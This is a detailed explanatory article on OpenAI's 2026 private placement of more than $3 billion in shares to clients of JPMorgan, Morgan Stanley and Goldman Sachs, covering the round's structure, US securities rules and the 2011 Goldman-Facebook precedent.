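# OpenAI's $3 billion share sale to individual investors in its 2026 funding round

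## What did OpenAI sell to individual investors in early 2026?

In early 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and then a private company, sold more than $3 billion of its shares to individual clients of the US banks JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI had aimed for $1 billion, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC (Babu, *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors*, Reuters). The sale was a small part of a fundraising in which investors, most of them large companies and professional funds, promised $122 billion. OpenAI (2026) announced the close on 31 March 2026 and valued the company at $852 billion, including the new money. Some accounts say April, perhaps because of time zones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) is timestamped 5:35 a.m. UTC on 1 April, when it was still the evening of 31 March in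 San Francisco.

OpenAI and the press often call these buyers "retail" investors, a term that usually covers anyone with a brokerage account. This sale went to selected bank clients, so "individual investors", meaning people investing their own money, is the safer term. OpenAI described the sale as the first time it had brought in investors "through bank channels". Employees already owned part of the company, so these buyers were not its first individual owners.

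### What a share in OpenAI is

These clients bought into OpenAI Group PBC, which has existed in that form only since October 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research and computing. *OpenAI が辿るビジネスの変遷* (阿部, 2026), a study for the Daiwa Institute of Research, lists investments in that subsidiary of about $6.6 billion in 2024 and commitments of up to $40 billion in the spring of 2025. Before the restructuring, then, OpenAI could raise private capital but could not offer ordinary stock. Its investors held limited claims on future profits. Microsoft, which had put in more than $13 billion since 2019, reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

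On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), still under the nonprofit's control, as board chair Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. A PBC has shareholders and can make profits, but it must also pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The new structure made it easier for OpenAI to raise money because the company "can issue traditional equity", as Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. SoftBank, Thrive and others had already promised money that depended on the change. The restructuring took nearly a year of talks with Microsoft, and OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

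阿部 treats the 2026 round as a result of the reorganisation. We can reasonably infer that the sale to bank clients also depended on the reorganisation, because OpenAI had no ordinary stock for banks to sell before October 2025.

In October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Every share OpenAI has issued since then has reduced those holders' percentages.

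Whatever its percentage stake, the Foundation alone can appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Nolan thought the restructuring might give shareholders a more prominent voice, but the bank clients' $3 billion buys only about 0.35% of the company at the round's valuation. They were buying a share of OpenAI's future value, with almost no say in how the company is run.

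OpenAI did not say in its March announcement what kind of stock the individuals received, or whether their rights matched those of the largest investors. It says that all its equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock", but that statement is about its October 2025 restructuring. Companies commonly issue preferred stock in later funding rounds, and its holders usually get paid before common stockholders if the company is sold or closes down.

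### Rounds, tranches and valuations

Harrow Ovens, an invented company, builds bread ovens. Its founders own all 800,000 of its shares, and it wants $2 million for a second workshop. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, define a *funding round* as a company raising money from several investors on the same or similar terms within a set period (SEC, 2024).

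Harrow and its investors first agree that the existing business is worth $8 million, or $10 a share. This is the *pre-money valuation*. The investors then pay $2 million for 200,000 new shares, which gives them 20% of the company. The *post-money valuation* is $10 million, the value of the existing business plus the new cash. Confusing the two is an expensive mistake, because if $8 million had been the post-money valuation, the same $2 million would have bought 25%.

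Subtracting the $122 billion raised from OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Both figures are based on a price that OpenAI and its investors agreed for new shares, not on a market price like a listed company's. The new shares amount to about a seventh of the company, and the $852 billion figure applies their price to all the shares.

A *tranche* is a slice of a round. If an investment fund supplies $1.5 million of Harrow's money and 20 clients of a local bank supply the other $500,000, the clients' part is the individual tranche. OpenAI's individual tranche is the more than $3 billion that came through the three banks. The word can also mean an instalment. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* uses it for payments of $10 billion each that the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank were due to make in July and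 October.

Because investors can pay in instalments, a company's committed capital can exceed the money it has received. If Harrow's fund has committed $2 million and pays $1 million now and $500,000 in the autumn, Harrow will have received $1.5 million by then. OpenAI's $122 billion is also committed capital, and part of it depended on later events.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a US company that sells shares must either register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. In a *private placement*, Harrow would use an exemption to sell shares to selected buyers without registration or a prospectus. In an *initial public offering* (IPO), Harrow would file a registration document, known as an S-1, containing its accounts, its risks and the terms of the offer. It could not sell any shares until the registration took effect. After that, members of the public could buy the shares,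 normally on a stock exchange, and Harrow would have to keep publishing its results.

Shares bought in a private placement are harder to resell than shares bought in an IPO. An IPO buyer can usually sell the next day, but Harrow's 20 bank clients hold what US law calls restricted securities, which they can resell only if the resale has its own exemption. Harrow may also add a *transfer restriction*, a contract term that stops them from selling or pledging the shares without its consent. Friar told both Axios and CNBC that OpenAI's sale was a private placement.

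### Who counts as wealthy enough

US rules reserve many private placements for *accredited investors*. The bulletin in which the SEC explains the term to the public, the SEC's *Accredited Investors*, gives a person three main ways to qualify:

- an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year;
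- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, leaving out the main home;
- a Series 7, 65 or 82 licence in good standing, which are qualifications for people who work in finance.

Debt on a home can decide whether its owner passes the net worth test. In the SEC's worked examples, three people each own $1,220,000 of assets besides their houses and owe $200,000 in ordinary debts. The first passes with a net worth of $1,020,000. The second fails with $920,000 because they borrowed $100,000 against the house within the past 60 days, which counts as a debt. The third also fails with $920,000 because their mortgage exceeds the value of the house by $100,000.

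The rationale for the test is that such people either understand the risks or can afford the loss, and so do not need the protections of a registered offering. Income and wealth are only rough measures of understanding. *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that the SEC has not adjusted the core amounts since 1982. Inflation has since lowered the thresholds in real terms, so many households now qualify that would not have in 1982.

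The same dollar thresholds applied throughout 2026. On 30 September the SEC (2026) asked for comments on other ways to qualify, including a new exam and the credentials of accountants, financial analysts and financial planners, but it announced no change to the thresholds. The proposal came too late for OpenAI's sale, and it was still only a proposal on 11 November, when O'Bannon (2026) wrote about it in *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors*.

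The threshold for a *qualified purchaser* is much higher. The statute, as reproduced in an SEC release, requires a person to own "not less than $5 million in investments", and salary does not count toward that amount. A surgeon who earns $600,000 a year and has $2 million in the stock market is an accredited investor but not a qualified purchaser.

The higher test matters mostly for funds. According to the SEC glossary, a private fund has two common ways to avoid regulation as an investment company under US law. It can have no more than 100 owners (250 for some small venture funds), or it can admit only qualified purchasers, in which case the 100-owner limit does not apply. Anyone raising money from hundreds of rich people for one private fund therefore has a reason to prefer the second option.

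Sales of private company shares often involve a *special purpose vehicle* (SPV), a company or fund set up to hold a single investment for many people. If Harrow's 20 bank clients bought through an SPV, the SPV would be Harrow's shareholder, and the clients would own pieces of the SPV.

The manager of such a vehicle may charge a *placement fee*, paid once for access; a *management fee*, paid every year; and *carry* (carried interest), a share of the profits. With carry of 20%, a client whose $100,000 doubles pays the manager $20,000 of the $100,000 gain.

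The money from OpenAI's round went to the company, unlike money in the *secondary market*, where investors trade existing shares with each other. If one of Harrow's clients later sells to a neighbour at $15 a share, the client makes the profit and Harrow receives nothing.

### How the facts are known

The most reliable source is OpenAI's own announcement of 31 March, in which the company stated how much it had raised, at what valuation, and that "over $3 billion" came from individuals. The announcement is promotional, however, and covers the individual tranche in one sentence. OpenAI did not identify the banks that placed the shares. It did name JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, but as lenders, among eleven banks behind a credit line of about $4.7 billion.

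Most of the other details come from Friar. On the day of the announcement, Friar spoke to Axios, which reported a private placement of "around $3 billion" with clients of three "very large banks" but didn't name them. The names came in the CNBC interview on 8 April. Babu wrote of "banks such as" JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which could include others, so identifying these as the three banks requires both interviews.

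The $1 billion target and the statement that this was the largest private placement the banks had ever done also come from that CNBC interview. Both may well be true, but Friar was describing the success of her own company's fundraising months before an expected IPO, and the Reuters report contains no figures from the banks to compare with her claim. The exact total is also slightly uncertain, because "over $3 billion", "around $3 billion" and three times the target are all rounded figures.

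OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of buyers, the minimum purchase or the resale terms. An offering document would normally settle these questions, but none is public. Press reports that rely on unnamed people fill some of the gaps. These people may have seen the terms first-hand, but readers cannot tell who they are or what they stood to gain by talking.

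## Where did the $3 billion fit in the $122 billion round?

OpenAI raised the $122 billion in stages over slightly more than a month. It announced the first stage on 27 February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and SoftBank $30 billion, together nine-tenths of the eventual total, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. OpenAI expected more "financial investors" to join as the round went on.

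OpenAI later said that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had anchored the round. Anchor investors commit large sums early, and later investors usually accept the price they agreed. Bank clients who bought in this round therefore probably paid the price that the three companies had settled with OpenAI in February.

All three companies also do business with OpenAI. On the day Amazon agreed to invest its $50 billion, OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works and what they're keeping secret*. Nvidia sells OpenAI most of its chips. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data centre site in Ohio, which in return will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively (Nvidia, 2026). An investor that is also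 a supplier can gain from OpenAI's spending even if the shares do poorly, so it may accept a higher price than investors who own only the shares, as the bank clients did. Later buyers such as the fund manager T. Rowe Price are a better check on the price because they have no chips or cloud services to sell, though they supplied far less money.

### From $110 billion to $122 billion

On 24 March, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that OpenAI was set to raise about $10 billion more from venture investors, which would take the total above $120 billion. The co-leads were the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price. Bloomberg relied partly on unnamed sources, but Friar confirmed on CNBC the same day that the company was seeking the extra money.

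A week later the round closed at $122 billion. Besides the anchors and the five co-leads, OpenAI named 19 other institutions, including Fidelity, Sequoia Capital, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the University of California's investment office. Microsoft also took part, but OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. Microsoft had not yet joined in February, when GeekWire noted a CNBC report that it had an option to do so.

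The three anchors account for all of the first $110 billion, so the money from individual bank clients must be part of the $12 billion that OpenAI added afterwards. Subtracting their total of a little over $3 billion leaves just under $9 billion for Microsoft, the five co-leads and the 19 other institutions, an average of about $360 million each. The bank clients together invested roughly eight times that average. They may have been the largest source of money after the anchors, but nobody outside the deal can be sure without Microsoft's figure.

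Axios broke the round down differently, into $110 billion from the anchors, $7 billion from the other institutions and around $3 billion from individuals. Those parts add up to $120 billion, although Axios reported the same $122 billion total as everyone else. Rounding to the nearest billion could explain less than $1 billion of the gap, because the anchors' amounts are exact and rounding would have lowered each of the other two figures by less than $500 million.

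None of the published accounts of the close explains the missing $2 billion. The $7 billion figure may have come from an earlier version of the round, though this is a guess. If the total had been $120 billion, as Bloomberg's report a week earlier suggested, subtracting $110 billion and $3 billion would leave exactly $7 billion. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Closes Record $122 Billion Funding Round at $852 Billion Valuation* and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) both attribute the whole $12 billion to a broader pool of investors that included the individuals, which avoids the discrepancy.

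The $852 billion valuation equals the February figure plus the full $122 billion round. That is the expected result if every investor paid the same price per share, but it doesn't prove that the individuals did, because their $3 billion was so small that a somewhat different price would hardly have changed the total.

### When the money was due

When the round closed, $75 billion of the $122 billion was not yet due. Amazon owed $35 billion at a later date, and Nvidia and SoftBank each owed two more instalments of $10 billion, on 1 July and 1 October. The $852 billion valuation included all of this money as though OpenAI already had it.

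Amazon's investment has the most detailed public terms. As a listed company, Amazon had to report the deal to the SEC, and it did so in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the day of the February announcement. An Amazon subsidiary agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's Series C preferred stock, with the purchase set for 31 March, subject to closing conditions. Under a separate agreement, it would buy another $35 billion of the same stock once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. That agreement would end if Amazon had not invested the full amount by the end of 2028.

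Amazon kept the milestones secret. Bloomberg described the condition as a technological milestone, and some journalists speculated that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone was something else. His remark does not fully rule out AGI, because it concerned agreements that end at AGI, and this milestone would start a payment.

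GeekWire also went through the longer agreement attached to the filing:

- If OpenAI reached the secret milestone, Amazon had five business days to buy all the remaining shares.
- If OpenAI gave notice of an IPO, Amazon had four weeks from the notice or five business days from the public S-1, whichever was later. It might therefore have to pay before the shares began trading.
- If a separate agreement between the two companies to develop products together came to an end, so did the $35 billion commitment. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how easily either side could end it.

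Amazon's exact commitment was $34,999,999,447.98, because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion. If Amazon was buying as many whole shares as $35 billion would cover, each share cost more than the $552.02 left over.

Amazon could buy any or all of the $35 billion in shares whenever it liked, at the February price, though press accounts tended to present the money as something it would pay only if certain events happened. To see why this right is valuable, suppose an investor may buy shares in Harrow Ovens, the invented bakery supplier, at $10 until the end of 2028, and must buy them if Harrow opens its second workshop or goes public. If the shares rise to $15, the investor can still buy at $10 and gain $5 a share. If they fall to $6 and neither event happens, the investor can let the agreement lapse. The protection is incomplete, since an IPO at $6 would still force a purchase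 at $10. But an individual who had paid the full $10 in March would not have the choice to wait.

Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to a securities filing reported on 2 August in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment, sending the final $35B* (Drecksler, 2026). OpenAI had not listed by then. Drecksler noted that Amazon did not identify the milestones that had released the money, but at least the first payment may not have depended on one. Meeting the secret milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy everything that remained within five business days, so a payment of $13.7 billion looks more like Amazon using its right to buy early. The milestone could still have triggered the second payment. Amazon had said in its February press release that it expected to invest the $35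 billion "in the coming months", so it probably never expected a long wait.

SoftBank's terms were simpler. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, at the $730 billion pre-money valuation. A listing could bring the later dates forward. SoftBank would receive preferred shares that convert automatically to common shares when OpenAI lists. Amazon and SoftBank both bought preferred stock, which makes it more likely that the bank clients did too, but neither company's terms cover anyone else's shares.

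In March, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company finds longer-term money. The Next Web described the loan as funding SoftBank's $30 billion commitment, but SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) also lists general corporate purposes. SoftBank made the first two payments entirely from this loan, as its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirm.

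SoftBank made the third payment on 1 October with money from bonds it had sold in September, according to its results of 10 November, as summarised in Chinese in 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). By then SoftBank had repaid the bridge loan and cancelled the rest of the facility. It had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI since 2024 and owned about 13% of the company, some 37 times the individuals' share.

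Nvidia's payments are harder to trace. Axios reported the July and October dates, but Nvidia reports its private investments as quarterly totals that do not list OpenAI separately. In the quarter when the round closed, Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds. In the next quarter, which included 1 July, it added a net $13.1 billion to its private holdings. On 26 July it still had $18 billion of equity investments to make before its financial year ended in January. Each figure is large enough to include a $10 billion instalment for OpenAI, so the totals are consistent with payment on schedule, but also with Nvidia having spent the money on other companies.

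### How large was the individual tranche?

The $3 billion from individual investors was about 2.5% of the $122 billion round and a quarter of the $12 billion that came after February. It bought about 0.35% of the company. These figures are based on exactly $3 billion, but OpenAI raised "over" that amount, so the true percentages are slightly higher.

Individuals supplied a larger share of the cash OpenAI received at first than of the full round. The table below shows the calculation in billions of dollars. It assumes that Nvidia paid $10 billion at the close and the rest on the dates Axios reported, and that Amazon made its later payments as Drecksler reported. It also assumes that everyone outside the three anchors, including the bank clients, paid in full at the close.

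| Received by | Amazon | Nvidia | SoftBank | Everyone else | Total | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 15 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 6.4% |
| 30 June | 28.7 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 60.7 | 4.9% |
| 2 August | 50 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 1 October | 50 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 122 | 2.5% |

So the bank clients supplied about 6% of the early cash. The weakest assumption is about when they paid, because OpenAI has not published a payment schedule for them. If Axios was right that the other institutions put in only $7 billion, and the unexplained $2 billion arrived later, the early total falls to $45 billion and the bank clients' share rises to 6.7%.

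The individuals' stake in the company would have shrunk over the same months. Under its agreement, Amazon receives shares as it pays for them. If Nvidia and SoftBank did the same, the company had taken in only $47 billion of new money at the start of April and was worth $777 billion at the round's price, so the individuals owned 0.39% of it. Their stake would then have fallen to 0.35% by October as the anchors paid for the rest of their shares. If the share price stayed the same, the individuals lost no money, because each new share brought in its full price in cash. But if the shares became more valuable, the anchors were still buying at February's price, and part of the gain passed to them from existing shareholders.

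### Why did OpenAI include individuals?

OpenAI was not yet profitable and needed money. The Deep Dive cites internal projections, first reported by The Information, that it would burn through $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, $3 billion would last about six weeks. But the individual investors' money came without a cloud contract or a chip order, and the anchor investors had yet to provide most of theirs.

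But OpenAI's need for money explains little about this sale. The original goal of $1 billion would have covered two weeks of spending at the projected rate and made up less than 1% of the final round. The goal is better evidence of motive than the $3 billion result, because OpenAI set it before knowing how much the banks' clients would buy. Twenty-five institutions were already sharing less than $9 billion, and asking them for another billion would presumably have been easier than arranging a new kind of sale through three banks. OpenAI also hadn't drawn on its $4.7 billion credit line.

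Friar explained the sale in terms of fairness. She told Axios that OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity should include "access to the economic upside" as well as to the technology. OpenAI made a similar argument in its closing announcement about letting more people share in the gains, but it was referring to its inclusion in several ARK Invest funds. It mentioned the bank sale in the previous sentence and gave no reason for it.

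This argument has some merit. Before the sale, people who were neither employees nor clients of the right investment funds had few ways to own any part of OpenAI. The sale widened the group of owners, but only slightly, and toward people who were already wealthy. OpenAI also had a much larger means of spreading its gains, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In February, OpenAI estimated that the round's valuation had raised the foundation's stake to more than $180 billion, about 60 times what the individuals invested. If OpenAI mainly wanted to share its profits widely, private banking clients were not an obvious place to start. The choice makes more sense as a first step toward selling shares to a wider public.

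The press most often explained the sale as preparation for an IPO. The Next Web argued that the sale created a group of individual supporters with a financial interest in a successful listing, which it thought could come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The Deep Dive also saw the sale as early groundwork for an IPO. The two articles' wording on this point is so similar that they should probably count as one opinion. Neither offers evidence from inside the company.

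Friar's remarks give the theory better support. On the day of the close, according to The Deep Dive, Friar said that the round "derisks somewhat" the path to public markets and that OpenAI was "starting to build that outcome". These comments were about the whole round, so they don't explain why OpenAI included individuals in it. But about a week later, in the same CNBC interview that revealed the $1 billion target, Friar said that OpenAI would set aside part of its IPO for individual investors. A private sale to bank clients would have helped OpenAI prepare for that by testing how much individuals wanted the shares at a known price and giving the company some experience of selling to them.

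The Next Web's suggestion that the sale built a meaningful shareholder base is less clear. Holders of 0.35% of the company can do little to support its share price after a listing, and they might want to sell as soon as they can. The number of buyers has not been published, but it would matter because a few hundred very rich clients would form a different shareholder base from tens of thousands of moderately rich ones.

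The terms of the round gave OpenAI another reason to want a smooth stock market listing. In March, a US listing was one of two events that would oblige Amazon to pay its remaining $35 billion, more than eleven times what the individuals had paid. If selling to bank clients made a listing even slightly easier, that could have been worth more to OpenAI than the $1 billion it set out to raise from them. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly made this connection, and the incentive was gone by early August, when Amazon had paid in full even though OpenAI was still unlisted.

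## How did the sale through the three banks work?

OpenAI tested individual demand through a private sale, and neither the company nor the banks have explained publicly how they ran it. Friar gave the target, the banks and the result in interviews. The rest must mostly be inferred from the usual practice in private placements and from a similar sale that Goldman Sachs ran for Facebook in 2011.

### From the target to the payment

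OpenAI's initial target was $1 billion. Friar gave that figure after the sale, and Babu does not report when OpenAI set it or who first suggested selling to bank clients. The banks may have suggested it, since Goldman approached Facebook about the Facebook sale, according to Facebook (2011).

The banks then had to decide which clients to contact. Their criteria are not public, but Troutman's *Facebook's Raw Deal*, an article by a US law firm, describes the normal procedure. The company hires a bank as its *placement agent* to find buyers. The bank contacts only investors who already have a relationship with it or with the company, and each of them signs a confidentiality agreement. The securities lawyer McKinney (2011) explained in *Facebook and the Challenge of Staying Private* that, by the standards of the time, the relationship had to be at least 30 days old and close enough for the seller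 to know the investor's finances or experience. One reason to sell through a bank is that its wealth managers already have such relationships with thousands of rich people whom OpenAI doesn't know.

Interested clients could look at a *data room*, a secure online store of company documents, though the evidence for this is a single anecdote. *OpenAI plans retail IPO shares as demand surges*, a news summary, reports that Friar told CNBC one bank's system broke after it opened the data room to investors. The summary doesn't name the bank or explain what broke, and Babu's report on the same interview leaves the story out. If the story is right, at least one bank gave clients access to company documents, probably many clients at once. It's hard to infer how many from the failure, because a system built for a few dozen professional investors could fail under a few hundred private clients.

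After reading the documents, a client normally signs a subscription agreement, which states how much they want to buy and confirms that they meet the legal requirements for investing. If clients ask for more than the company planned to sell, it can sell more shares or reduce the orders. OpenAI sold more, raising three times its target. It may also have reduced some orders, but no published account describes how it divided the shares among clients.

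How the clients paid is also unknown. In a direct sale, each client would pay OpenAI and appear on its list of shareholders. If a bank set up an SPV, the clients would pay the SPV, which would pass the money to OpenAI in return for one block of shares. Axios reported that some of the anchors' money was due to arrive in the week the round closed. The bank clients' money may have arrived at about the same time.

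Neither the minimum purchase nor the split between the three banks is public. Friar claimed that this was the largest private placement the banks had ever done. If she meant each bank separately, Goldman's clients must have bought more than the $1 billion they put into Facebook in 2011, which would be at least about a third of the total. But she may have meant the three banks' combined sale, in which case her claim doesn't indicate how they split it.

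### Goldman's Facebook offer in 2011

In early January 2011 Goldman offered its wealthy clients up to $1.5 billion of shares in Facebook, then a private company, at a valuation of $50 billion. Goldman, funds it managed and the investment firm Digital Sky Technologies had invested $500 million at the same valuation a few weeks earlier. The clients would invest through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) set up by Goldman.

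Clients needed a net worth of at least $10 million to take part in the offer, according to *Is Goldman forgetting someone on Facebook deal* (2011), by Primack, a journalist at Fortune. They had to invest at least $2 million and could not get their money out before 2013. McKinney lists the charges as a 4% placement fee, 0.5% set aside for expenses, and 5% of any gains. A client who invested the minimum would therefore pay an $80,000 placement fee and $10,000 towards expenses, plus $100,000 of the profit if the shares doubled.

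In Goldman's 2011 Facebook deal, clients asked for more than $3 billion, according to a source in Primack's *New Facebook-Goldman info, including WHY Facebook is doing the deal* (2011). Goldman moved the deadline up by a day and decided to turn away clients who wanted to invest only the $2 million minimum. On the evening before the new deadline, it still had not sent the private placement memorandum, the main document describing the investment and its risks. OpenAI's buyers, by contrast, seem to have had access to a data room.

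Facebook could accept anything from $375 million to $1.5 billion. It took $1 billion, although clients wanted to invest more. In 2026, OpenAI instead let its sale grow well past its target.

None of Facebook's $1 billion came from Goldman's American clients. Goldman excluded them from the sale on 17 January, saying that because of the heavy press coverage, the sale might not comply with US rules on private placements. *Sorry, Americans* (Segall, 2011) reports the bank as saying that nobody else had required or requested the decision. The legal problem was Regulation D, the set of SEC rules that companies use for most private placements. At the time, sellers relying on those rules could not use *general solicitation*, meaning advertising or other public efforts to find buyers.

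Primack thought Goldman was making excuses. Primack (2011) argued in *Goldman Sachs* that the ban applied to the company and anyone acting for it, so newspaper coverage didn't make a private sale illegal. Primack suspected that someone at Goldman, or working for it, had leaked the offer to the New York Times. Even such a leak might not have broken the ban, because Goldman had emailed its clients before the newspaper published its story. Troutman saw no apparent fault by Goldman or Facebook and blamed the leak on someone else.

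Primack's reading fits the text of the rule, but Goldman had good reason to be careful. The SEC interpreted solicitation broadly, so it could include anything that aroused public interest in the shares, and the agency had already opened an inquiry into the offer. If Goldman had gone ahead in the US and lost the exemption, it would have sold unregistered shares to the public, and the buyers could have demanded their money back. Sales outside the US fell under Regulation S, which did not ban general solicitation. Goldman completed the sale on 21 January, selling only to non-US clients.

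### Which exemption did OpenAI use?

Congress told the SEC to relax the ban in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. Since 2013 a company using Rule 506 of Regulation D has had a choice:

- Under *Rule 506(b)*, it still cannot advertise. It can sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 other people who understand the risks, and it can usually accept a buyer's own statement that they are accredited.
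- Under *Rule 506(c)*, it can advertise, but every buyer must be accredited and the seller must take reasonable steps to check, for example by looking at tax returns. Since March 2025, SEC staff have also accepted a high minimum purchase, such as $200,000 for an individual, together with written assurances from the buyer.

Neither rule limits how much money a company can raise. OpenAI has not announced which one it used, and Friar's phrase "private placement" fits both. An unadvertised sale to a bank's existing clients is typical of Rule 506(b).

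But OpenAI had announced the first stage of its round in February, and Friar had discussed the search for more money on television a week before the close. On Primack's reading of the ban, this is riskier than a leak, because the publicity came from the company itself. OpenAI could still plausibly have used either rule. The publicity may have been allowed under Rule 506(b), since Friar was talking about professional investors and did not invite viewers to buy. Rule 506(c) would have removed the doubt, and the extra checks would have been easy for banks that already knew their clients' finances.

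If the clients bought through an SPV, OpenAI sold shares to the SPV and the SPV sold interests in itself to the clients, and each sale needed an exemption. An SPV formed just to buy these shares generally counts as accredited only if all its owners are, so using one does not let a seller avoid the accredited investor test.

### How many people could have bought?

A private company also has to watch how many shareholders it has, because Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to register its shares with the SEC and start publishing regular accounts once too many people hold one class of them. In 2011 the threshold was 500 *holders of record*, the owners listed in the company's records. The JOBS Act raised it to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and excluded most shares that employees receive as pay from the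 count.

An SPV normally counts as one holder of record, however many people own parts of it. If Harrow Ovens, the invented bakery supplier, sold shares to 20 bank clients through an SPV, it would gain one holder of record rather than the 20 it would gain by selling to them directly.

A company must count everyone behind an SPV if it knows, or has reason to know, that people are using the SPV "primarily to circumvent" the threshold. McKinney thought a bank could point to other purposes, such as stopping the owners from selling early, putting one manager in charge of the investment, or earning fees. The SEC had rarely used this exception by 2011. Its chair at the time, Mary Schapiro, knew of only one court opinion on it, according to Cohen & Gresser's *The Increasingly Public Market for Private Companies*. In that case, the court let a trust with hundreds of employees behind it count as a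 single holder.

Facebook was close to the old threshold of 500 holders when Goldman's clients invested. It said that it had expected to pass 500 in 2011 anyway, and that it would start publishing accounts by 30 April 2012. *The "Facebook Problem," Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule*, an article by the law firm ECJ, instead attributes that promise to concern that the SEC would count the people behind Goldman's SPV. Primack had heard that Facebook wanted the money partly to buy shares from employees, which would stop them from selling to outsiders and help keep its holders below 500. That aim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's statement that it expected to pass the threshold regardless.

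The rule was less of a concern for OpenAI. A company counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and then has 120 days to register. If OpenAI's year ends in December, the people who bought in March 2026 could not have forced it to register until the spring of 2027. At the time of the sale, journalists already expected OpenAI to hold an IPO before that deadline, which would require at least as much disclosure. The threshold is therefore a weak reason to think that OpenAI insisted on SPVs. A better reason is that a company that needs votes or signatures would find it easier to deal with three SPVs than with thousands of individuals.

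SPVs have limits of their own, because they need an exemption from regulation as investment companies. Section 3(c)(1) of the Investment Company Act exempts funds with up to 100 owners, and Section 3(c)(7) exempts funds that admit only qualified purchasers. Section 12(g) applies to the SPV as well as to the company whose shares it holds, so managers have a reason to keep even a 3(c)(7) fund below 2,000 owners.

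These limits allow a rough estimate of how many people could have bought OpenAI shares. The table assumes that the clients invested exactly $3 billion, that all were accredited investors, and that nobody wanted to trigger registration under Section 12(g). For the SPVs, it also assumes one vehicle per bank.

| How clients held the shares | Most buyers possible | Smallest possible average purchase |
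|---|---|---|
| Through three 3(c)(1) SPVs | 300 | $10 million |
| Directly | 1,999 | about $1.5 million |
| Through three 3(c)(7) SPVs | 5,997 | about $500,000 |

The true maximum for direct buyers would be lower than 1,999, because they would share that limit with everyone else who held the same class of stock. The SPV figures could be too low if each bank used several vehicles.

Of the two kinds of SPV, the 3(c)(7) kind seems more likely. Goldman's wealth clients have an average account of about $70 million, and Morgan Stanley typically works with people who have at least $20 million, according to Private Banker International's summary of a Financial Times report. Most such clients would easily pass the $5 million test for a qualified purchaser, and limiting each bank to 100 of them would have made it much harder to raise $3 billion. A few thousand buyers is therefore a reasonable upper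 estimate, if the banks used SPVs at all.

### Did clients hold shares directly or through SPVs?

The best evidence that the banks used SPVs comes from another AI company's fundraising. Private Banker International reported that Goldman and Morgan Stanley both used SPVs, on different fee terms, to bring wealthy clients into Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. OpenAI closed its round only weeks later, and the same two banks were selling much the same kind of investment to the same kind of client, so they would have had little reason to invent a new arrangement. This is not proof, because the Anthropic report does not cover JPMorgan and OpenAI could have negotiated different terms.

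Emily Zheng, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, also thought that the individuals had not become direct shareholders. She said in Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs* that OpenAI had routed them through banks and investment funds "rather than directly onto the cap table", the list of who owns a company. Zheng was explaining why the approach suited OpenAI and did not cite any terms of the sale, so her remark may rest on the same general knowledge of how banks work.

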